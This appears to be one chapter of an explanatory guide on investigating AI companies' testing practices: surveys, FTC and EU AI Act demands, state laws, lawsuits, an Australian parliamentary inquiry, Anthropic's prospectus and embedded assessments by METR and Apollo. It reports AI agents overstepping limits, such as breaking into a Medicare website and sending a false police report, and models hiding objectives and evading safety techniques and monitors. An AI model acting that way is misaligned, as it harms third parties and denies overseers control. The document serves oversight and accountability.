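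Neither method works for a team of ten. If all ten testers respond with p at 0.7, the die alone creates a standard error of about 36 percentage points, or between three and four people. Two "yes" answers would give an estimate of −25%. A ten-person list experiment would have only five people in each group. Even a perfect estimate that three of the ten left out a result would not identify the result, and an investigator needs to know which result it was to look for a record of it. For a small team, a careful interview is a better choice.

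### Rewarding honest answers

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed another approach in 2004, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. It gives people a reason to answer honestly even when nobody can check their answers. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = log(share who gave it / average predicted share).

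The average here is a geometric mean, and a separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose 40% of testers say they left out a result, and everyone predicted 25%. A "yes" scores log(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47, and a "no" scores log(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22.

This method rewards honesty because people treat their own experience as evidence about others. A tester who left out a result tends to think this is more common than her colleagues think it is. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than respondents predict, and someone who never left out a result expects the same of "no". Prelec proved that if everyone else answers honestly, each person's best choice is to do so too. The proof assumes a large group whose members draw the same conclusions from the same experience.

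Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the method in 2012 to study misconduct among research psychologists. They emailed an anonymous survey to 5,964 psychologists at American universities, and 2,155 responded. The survey asked whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable practices, how many of their colleagues had, and how many of those colleagues would admit it.

The researchers promised everyone a donation to charity. They told one randomly chosen group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were according to Prelec's scoring, and gave the control group no such incentive. These are some of the admission rates:

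| Practice | Control group | Truth-serum group |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to report all of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Selectively reporting studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Reporting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The incentive made little difference to how often people admitted to practices that many psychologists consider acceptable, and relatively more for practices that are harder to defend. This fits the idea that people mainly hide what they are ashamed of. Several of the practices have close equivalents in AI testing, such as reporting only the runs that went well.

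But nobody compared the answers with records, so the higher rates aren't necessarily more accurate. Almost two-thirds of the psychologists didn't respond, and they may have had more to hide or less interest in the subject. The participants also had to trust the researchers' claim that the scoring could measure honesty.

Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz raised a different objection in 2016. The survey asked whether people had ever done something, so a psychologist who had done it once in 30 years counted the same as one who did it in every study. Some questions were also ambiguous, since leaving out an irrelevant measure can be justified. When Fiedler and Schwarz surveyed German psychologists with more precise wording and asked how often they did these things, the rates were much lower. This is another reason to ask AI testers about one named release rather than whether they have ever left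 out a result.

The truth serum is no better suited to a team of ten than the other methods, because each person's answer changes the share of people giving that answer by ten percentage points, and the team may agree on its answers beforehand. The reward may also be too small, since a donation to charity is unlikely to persuade a tester who stands to lose $100,000 on her stock.

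## Records obtained through courts, regulators and legislatures

If a company won't answer voluntarily, a court, regulator or legislature can sometimes order it to. These bodies can obtain internal test results, emails and logs, and anyone who lies to them risks a fine or prison. Researchers and journalists can't use most of these powers, but they can read whatever becomes public. They can also send a claim sheet to someone who has these powers, such as a parliamentary committee before a hearing.

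| Power | Who can use it | What it reaches | Usual delay | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil investigative demand | The US Federal Trade Commission | Documents, written answers and sworn testimony | Weeks or months for documents, years for a case | Usually nothing, unless the agency sues or settles |
| Request or evaluation under the EU's AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Documents about testing, and the model itself | Months | Perhaps a decision at the end |
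| State transparency law | State officials enforce it, and anyone can read what companies publish | Safety frameworks, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports | By the day of release, or days after an incident | The published part, sometimes with redactions |
| Lawsuit | Someone with a legal claim against the company | Documents and testimony relevant to the claim | Often two or three years to trial | Filings and trial exhibits, unless a judge seals them |
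| Parliamentary inquiry | A committee of the legislature | Witnesses and papers, mostly within its own country | Weeks to months | Most hearings, and any papers placed before parliament |
| Share prospectus | Nobody has to ask, because the law requires one | Facts that matter to investors | Whenever the company first sells shares to the public | Nearly all of it |

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

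The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US law against unfair and deceptive business practices. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena it can issue without suing anyone. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

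Judging by its request for marketing materials, the FTC is probably looking for deceptive claims. A company may deceive the public if it advertises a model as carefully tested when its own files show otherwise, but running a weak test is not deceptive in itself. The FTC may therefore take less interest in tests that the company never mentioned publicly, which are often the ones an investigator most wants to know about.

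On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) gives no names, and the spokesperson said only that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (Infobae, 2026) reports that by 4 November the FTC had set no date for the testimony and taken no formal action against either company. It also notes that an investigation is not an accusation.

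*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported in September that the FTC is also looking at METR, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both used to examine incidents involving their agents. Curi's source said the FTC would send demands to outside organisations later. These demands could be very informative, because METR may hold emails, drafts and test logs that its agreements with the companies stop it from publishing. A confidentiality agreement doesn't normally excuse anyone from answering a subpoena. However, developers may share less with METR if they expect the FTC to read what they share.

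The investigation covers more than the attack on Hugging Face. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, began it before OpenAI disclosed that attack. In September Ferguson said that reviews of the logs had shown the AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. His claim can be checked against the logs, which should contain the instructions.

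A company that objects to a demand normally has 20 days to petition the FTC to narrow or cancel it. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency about something important is punishable by up to five years in prison, as is perjury.

Outsiders usually can't read what the FTC collects, because the law exempts that material from freedom-of-information requests. But the FTC publishes companies' petitions against its demands for information, with any confidential passages removed. A petition may have the demand attached, which would show what the agency asked about testing.

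The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a study, under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. In January 2024 it sent such orders to OpenAI, Anthropic and three of their investors, asking about their partnerships and giving them 45 days to reply. Its staff published a report on the answers a year later. The public would probably learn more from a similar study of pre-deployment testing than from the current investigation, which may end without the FTC publishing anything.

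An FTC 6(b) order can cover informal messages as well as official documents. In October 2026, the FTC sent nine companies an order about how they use personal data to set prices and pay. According to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*, the order's definition of "document" covers chats, texts, employees' own devices and conversations with AI tools. An order about testing that used the same definition could cover a Signal discussion of a bad result, unless someone had set the messages to disappear.

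### Requests under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, try to break their safeguards, and document both. An annex to the act requires the documentation to cover the evaluation methods and results and any red-teaming by the company or outsiders. Article 91 lets the European Commission request these documents, along with anything else it needs to check whether a company is complying. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

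Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its purpose, the information required and a deadline, and must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is

0.03 × €50 billion = €1.5 billion.

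The Commission can also fine a company for giving a wrong answer through negligence. This makes an answer under Article 91 much better evidence than the same answer in the Future of Life Institute's survey, which carries no penalty for wrong answers.

If a developer's documents aren't enough, Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Office can demand access to the model, including its source code. It could therefore repeat a company's test and find that the published result was wrong, but that wouldn't show how long the original testers worked or who read their report.

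It isn't clear when the AI Office first asked about outside testing. Mondaq dates the office's first requests to 29 August and lists their subjects as safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes requests to Anthropic and OpenAI on nearly the same subjects, but places them after a meeting of the Commission's scientific advisers on 9 October. There may have been two rounds of requests, or one of the dates may be wrong.

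Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in November that the companies had answered the first questions and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, about the number of incidents and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had reported incidents, as the act requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents have been doing. An honest answer given under threat of a large fine can therefore still omit incidents the company hasn't noticed.

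Punto Informatico calls the requests an investigation. Virkkunen described them as the first step, after which the Commission could open one.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the act covers testing. Some argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the AI Office can ask how OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI released it and has to keep the documentation, but may not be able to ask about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back.

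The Commission hasn't published the answers. People can ask it for documents under EU law, but it can refuse in order to protect an investigation or commercial secrets.

### What state laws make companies publish and file

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A redaction therefore shows an investigator that a fuller record exists and that a court could still ask for it.

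Other reports go only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This is one of the few legal duties that directly cover internal use. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents.

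Many alarming events in testing may not count as critical safety incidents. If a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, the developer has to report it only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an agent breaks into a website during an evaluation but hurts nobody, that might not count.

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own safety framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban isn't limited to official filings, so it could apply to a blog post or a reply to a researcher's questionnaire.

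The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine. The rule is easier to enforce against a checkable claim than against a vague one such as "our testing was rigorous".

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar publication rules but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Its penalties, which also cover false statements, rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

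### What a lawsuit can bring out

In an American lawsuit, each side can obtain evidence from the other before trial through a process called discovery. Lawyers can demand documents, send written questions and question witnesses under oath. They can also require a company to choose someone to testify on its behalf about listed subjects, such as which version of a model its testers had. The company has to prepare that person, who can't simply reply that another team would know. Lawyers can also subpoena outside assessors.

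Discovery in a lawsuit covers only material relevant to the claims. On the day of the FTC's demands, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about its chatbot's safety, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Discovery in their case could cover tests of how ChatGPT responds to a distressed teenager, but probably not tests of whether it helps with biological weapons. California's separate suit over OpenAI's testing practices might allow broader discovery.

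Attorney-client privilege lets companies withhold confidential communications with their lawyers about legal advice. A related rule protects documents prepared for a lawsuit. In 1981 the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* that the privilege protects what an employee tells the company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. The privilege therefore doesn't allow an engineer to refuse to say whether she ran a test, even if she told a lawyer about it.

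Companies sometimes have their lawyers commission a technical report in the hope of keeping it secret. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million people from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers had the security firm Mandiant investigate. Customers suing the bank asked for Mandiant's report. In 2020 a judge ordered the bank to hand it over, because the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for this kind of work and would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. An AI developer whose lawyers commissioned a review of an escaped agent might also have to hand over the report.

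A company that withholds documents as privileged normally has to list them, often with the date, author and recipients of each. The list can be useful even if the claim of privilege succeeds. For example, an entry for an email about test results from the head of safety to the chief executive, dated the day before a release, would help to establish who knew about the results and when.

Most of what the two sides in a lawsuit exchange never becomes public. Judges usually approve an order that keeps it confidential, and documents become public mainly when someone attaches them to a court filing or uses them at trial. The company can then ask the judge to seal them. American courts presume that the public may see court records, so the company has to give good reasons, and trade secrets often qualify. News organisations can ask a judge to unseal a document. If the parties settle first, as they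 do in many cases, the evidence may stay private permanently.

It helps to note which stage of a case a claim comes from. The claims in the eight states' complaint are allegations that no court has tested. A complaint may quote an internal email accurately but leave out the next sentence, so it is worth waiting for the full email. The company's formal answer can be useful because the company has to admit, deny or claim not to know each allegation, and it can't easily take back an admission. Testimony is stronger once the other side has cross-examined the witness. A verdict settles only the questions put to the court, so a jury could find that a company misled its customers without deciding whether a week of testing was enough.

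### Australia's inquiry into OpenAI

Parliaments can work much faster than courts. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website in June and retrieved unpublished statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reports that a parliamentary inquiry into AI called the chief executives of both companies. The inquiry heard from the companies on 6 October.

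Sam Altman declined to attend the Australian inquiry. Australian committees can summon witnesses within the country and punish false evidence, but they can't force someone in California to attend. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. He said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025 for other breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). That review should produce a record that a regulator could later request.

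Kwon also said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that this monitoring had let OpenAI warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. If the monitoring is new, his evidence supports the two employees' earlier warning to executives that monitoring was poor.

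Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach in Australia. That figure doesn't show how likely the search was to find a breach. A committee could ask Anthropic to run the same search on transcripts of incidents it already knows about and count how many it finds. The search's reliability matters because Anthropic disclosed only in October that one of its models had sent a false homicide report to police in Philadelphia in July.

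Documents followed seven weeks after the hearing. On 23 November, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which means that she formally placed them before parliament, where anyone can read them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the events:

- On 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time, the agent got into the Medicare site. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model.
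- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs.
- On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed an address that receives security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message the following afternoon.
- On 15 September, the agency that runs Medicare confirmed that its site had the weakness OpenAI described.

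The Straits Times dates the breach to 18 June, which is probably the American date for the same moment. The documents show when the agent acted, roughly what kind of version it was, and what task it had, all of which an investigator would want to know about any test. But the Australian officials couldn't inspect OpenAI's systems, so details of what happened inside the company must come largely from OpenAI. The emails are good evidence of what OpenAI told the government and when, but weaker evidence that its account was complete.

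A letter from individual politicians, such as the one Greg Casar sent OpenAI, can't legally compel a company to respond. In the US Congress, a committee can issue a subpoena, but an ordinary member can't.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file an S-1, which includes a prospectus. Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October 2026. Investors can sue over an untrue or misleading statement of an important fact in the final version, and don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they checked the facts with reasonable care. Someone who wilfully lies in the filing can go to prison for up to five years.

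Anthropic admits in the S-1 that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. The company says its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic also warns that its models increasingly do its research, including its safety research, so a misbehaving model could undermine that work.

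CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports a further warning that new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the warning that progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also describes its release decisions as judgement calls and can't guarantee that it will spot every capability it should restrict. Anthropic does commit to checking its models before release, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

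Companies list a wide range of possible problems in these warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a statement that something "may decline" is weak evidence that it has. The warnings also don't show when any particular test was run, which version was tested or what the result was.

A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook on this ground. Facebook had warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data, when it allegedly knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. An investigator could therefore ask Anthropic's staff whether the company's ability to measure alignment had already declined by 26 October. An internal memo from before that date recording such a decline would matter to investors as well as to researchers.

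The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, reviews each S-1 and can ask the company by letter to explain or change it. It publishes its letters and the company's replies at least 20 business days after the review ends. Investigators can search the letters for questions about testing and compare successive versions of the S-1 to see which sentences the company changed.

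## Access granted by the company to outside assessors

Some AI developers voluntarily let outside assessors read internal documents, talk to staff and test unreleased models. Assessors can learn things that no leaderboard or questionnaire would reveal, usually within weeks or months. But the company sets most of the terms, so readers of their findings need to know what the assessors could see, whom they could interview and what they had to leave out.

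Outside assessors get the most access in an embedded assessment, where they work inside the company with access to its systems and staff. Developers gradually expanded access to this level during 2025 and 2026, mostly with METR.

### From reading a report to working in the office

In summer 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 committing sabotage that contributed to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked the argument. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by one of its own safety teams, samples of test data, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. Anthropic answered further questions in writing, and METR interviewed key employees.

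METR asked Anthropic, among other things, whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on, such as the system card. Any investigator could ask a company the same question. METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one OpenAI had completed for GPT-5, but could not publish the answers.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in the report. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced them reasonably against transparency, and whether anything hidden affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small and justified. Some concealed how much more computing power was used to train Opus 4, which mattered for judging how capable the model was. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added that it had shared an estimate with METR, though the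 figure is still hidden from readers.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 problems with Anthropic's report, six of them significant. The published review lists 12, three of them significant, partly because Anthropic had corrected the report in the meantime. Readers know about the drop only because METR mentioned it in a footnote. An investigator who wants to know what an assessment changed should therefore ask the assessor how many problems its first draft listed.

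METR then examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared unpublished information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which unpublished facts it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

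The exercise covered each company's use of AI from 16 February to 16 March, and METR did not tie it to any public release. It is therefore better evidence of how the companies managed internal deployment than of how they tested a particular model.

### Leaving silently

A company could leave METR's exercise without anyone announcing that it had taken part, as long as it had not yet approved any unpublished fact for the report. Suppose five companies join such an exercise and the assessor finds serious problems at two of them. If both leave, the public report covers only the other three and shows a 0% rate of serious problems instead of 40%.

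A silent exit also prevents the unravelling described earlier, in which outsiders grow suspicious of companies that stay silent, because outsiders don't know the company was ever involved. The four companies in METR's report deserve some credit for staying, but their names don't show how many companies started.

METR disclosed other compromises. It mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, so companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the report. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR says its need for good working relationships with the companies affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions, but it stands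 by its conclusions.

During the same period, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking its systems for monitoring AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to do similar work at OpenAI, separately from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers, who used OpenAI's devices and could not take them off the premises. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They could not independently disclose that OpenAI had redacted it.

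Because of that last term, a reader may not know whether OpenAI removed anything, so a short public summary could mean that there was little to report or that the company cut most of it. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman then promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations that followed, who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe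 all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

A week later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work with company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says this access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic staff can otherwise share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic is generally willing to share details of the architecture, after an internal check, if they really matter to an assessment.

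Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. This is a large improvement for readers over the OpenAI pilot two months earlier. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November.

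METR is the only assessor with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers. Assessors in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can publish without approval, subject to similar redactions. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest tier. "Anthropic's outside evaluators" can therefore mean people with very different rights, so it helps to check which tier a report comes from.

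OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, with four assessors:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is examining whether training encouraged models to work covertly against the company, whether strong tests can provoke this, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two have provisionally agreed on another assessment of monitoring.
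- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, is using its software to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

OpenAI and Transluce also plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 on how test results inform release decisions. This could be the most useful assessment for an investigator, because the effect of a test on a release is usually the hardest fact to establish. However, thezvi notes that in the first assessment Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. If the same term applied in 2027, Transluce could not publish what it learned about a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI tested and then held back.

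The blogger also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This seriously limits anyone trying to find out who objected to a release, since people often object informally. OpenAI answers that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

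### The terms compared

The table leaves out Goodfire because the company's only description of its access, "deep access" to OpenAI's internal models and systems, is too vague to compare.

| Arrangement | What assessors can see | Whom they can interview | Who can redact | Whether assessors can describe redactions | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review at Anthropic, 2025 | The unredacted risk report, an internal review of it, test data | Key employees | Anthropic, in its own report | Yes | METR |
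| METR with four companies, early 2026 | The best internal models and their reasoning; facts about internal use | Unclear | Each company, for its own information | Yes, but METR noted only those it thought highly relevant | METR |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Internal code and documents | Some technical staff | OpenAI | No | METR for its own part; unclear for Redwood |
| Accenture at Anthropic, announced September 2026 | Still under discussion; more limited than METR's access | Employees, as planned | Anthropic, which can also withhold approval of a new evaluator's report | Unclear | Anthropic |
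| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Staff in general | Anthropic, in narrow categories | Yes, and METR can criticise them | METR |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring records | Staff OpenAI has approved; others with OpenAI's involvement | OpenAI, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Yes | Unclear |
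| METR at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Checkpoints and records from one training run | Unclear | OpenAI, by its usual practice | Major ones, according to OpenAI | METR |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Researchers OpenAI has approved | OpenAI, by its usual practice | Major ones, according to OpenAI | Unclear |

METR's *Featured Research* explains that METR takes no payment for this work, but companies let it access and use their models for free. OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute suggest that the company has paid Apollo before.

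A company can also influence a report without redacting it. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face attack, though the researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same. Readers can see a blacked-out line but not edits like these, so it is worth asking assessors to keep the draft they first sent to the company.

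Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and the staff they interview. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, but the objection is fair. A company that picks the interviewees can avoid people who disagree with it without redacting anything.

### What a refused attestation means

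Apollo, as mentioned earlier, can publish what OpenAI staff tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for two days in August. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records. If it finds the gap, it can publish that finding without relying on the engineer's account. If the records are missing or Apollo isn't allowed to see them, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal but not what the engineer said.

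An attestation is much better evidence than an anonymous quotation, since OpenAI has to take responsibility for it. If the statement concerned catastrophic risk, California's ban on misleading statements might also apply. But OpenAI's lawyers may agree to a narrower statement than the employee made. For example, "Monitoring was interrupted for maintenance" could be true and still leave out that nobody had approved the interruption.

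It is tempting to treat a refusal as a confession. Let q be the probability that the employee's claim is true before Apollo asks, and a the probability that OpenAI attests to such a claim if it is true. If OpenAI never attests to a false claim, then

probability that the claim is true after a refusal = q(1 − a) / (q(1 − a) + 1 − q).

Suppose q, the probability that the employee's claim is true before OpenAI responds, is 80%. If OpenAI normally attests to 90% of true claims, a refusal lowers the probability to about 29%, because the most likely explanation is that the employee was wrong. If OpenAI attests to only 25% of true claims, a refusal lowers it to 75%. Under these assumptions, a refusal never makes the claim more likely, but it shows that Apollo heard something relevant that it couldn't confirm any other way.

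Readers can learn more from several refusals than from one. It would be reassuring if OpenAI attested to 18 statements and declined two, but much more worrying if it declined only those that made it look bad. Apollo could help by publishing how many attestations it requested, how many OpenAI declined, which topics they concerned and whether the declined ones were unfavourable.

The rule also puts sources at risk. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm that a monitor was off for two days, OpenAI learns that somebody told Apollo, and perhaps only four people knew. Apollo should therefore search the records first and ask for an attestation last. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October all said the new arrangements make it easy for the company to hide things. They have a grievance, but a cautious employee could reach the same conclusion by reading the terms.

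### The companies' reasons for limits

Companies have some good reasons to restrict what assessors see and publish. An assessor who learns how one developer trains its models might later work for a rival and find it hard to forget what she learned. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having staff watch the assessors and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR's team at Anthropic already works separately from the rest of METR, including colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

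Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to show this material to assessors, who publish their evidence and conclusions.

This works less well when outsiders need the secret information as evidence. Someone judging whether a model is dangerous may need to know how much computing power went into it, which is also what a competitor would most like to know. Anthropic dealt with this problem in its sabotage report by keeping the number secret and disclosing that METR had seen it and found the redaction appropriate. Readers then have to trust METR's judgement instead of relying on Anthropic's alone.

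Apollo's attestation rule, which bars it from publishing unconfirmed remarks, is also defensible. Honest witnesses make many mistakes, and a remark made in a corridor may be third-hand, so the rule protects the company from rumours and readers from errors. But OpenAI decides whether to confirm the remarks, and it has an interest in the answer. Apollo could instead publish them as unconfirmed, with OpenAI's reply beside them, as newspapers do.

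Trade secrets are a weaker reason for limiting whom assessors can talk to. If all employees sign the same confidentiality terms, those the company keeps from assessors aren't inherently more likely to leak than those it makes available. Anthropic generally lets its staff talk to METR but puts particular subjects off limits, which protects its secrets without letting it choose which opinions METR hears.

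### Two proposals for doing it better

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine the company as a whole, rather than mostly a particular system.

| Level | What it involves | Status according to the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best practice in AI at the start of 2026 | A baseline for all frontier AI |
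| AAL-2 | More unpublished information, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader look at the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's work inside Anthropic is probably closer to AAL-2 than its 2025 review was, because METR can look things up without asking. But even good assessments today can't rule out that a company is deliberately deceiving the assessors. Someone who reads that "independent experts found no evidence" of a problem should ask whether those experts could have found evidence the company wanted to hide.

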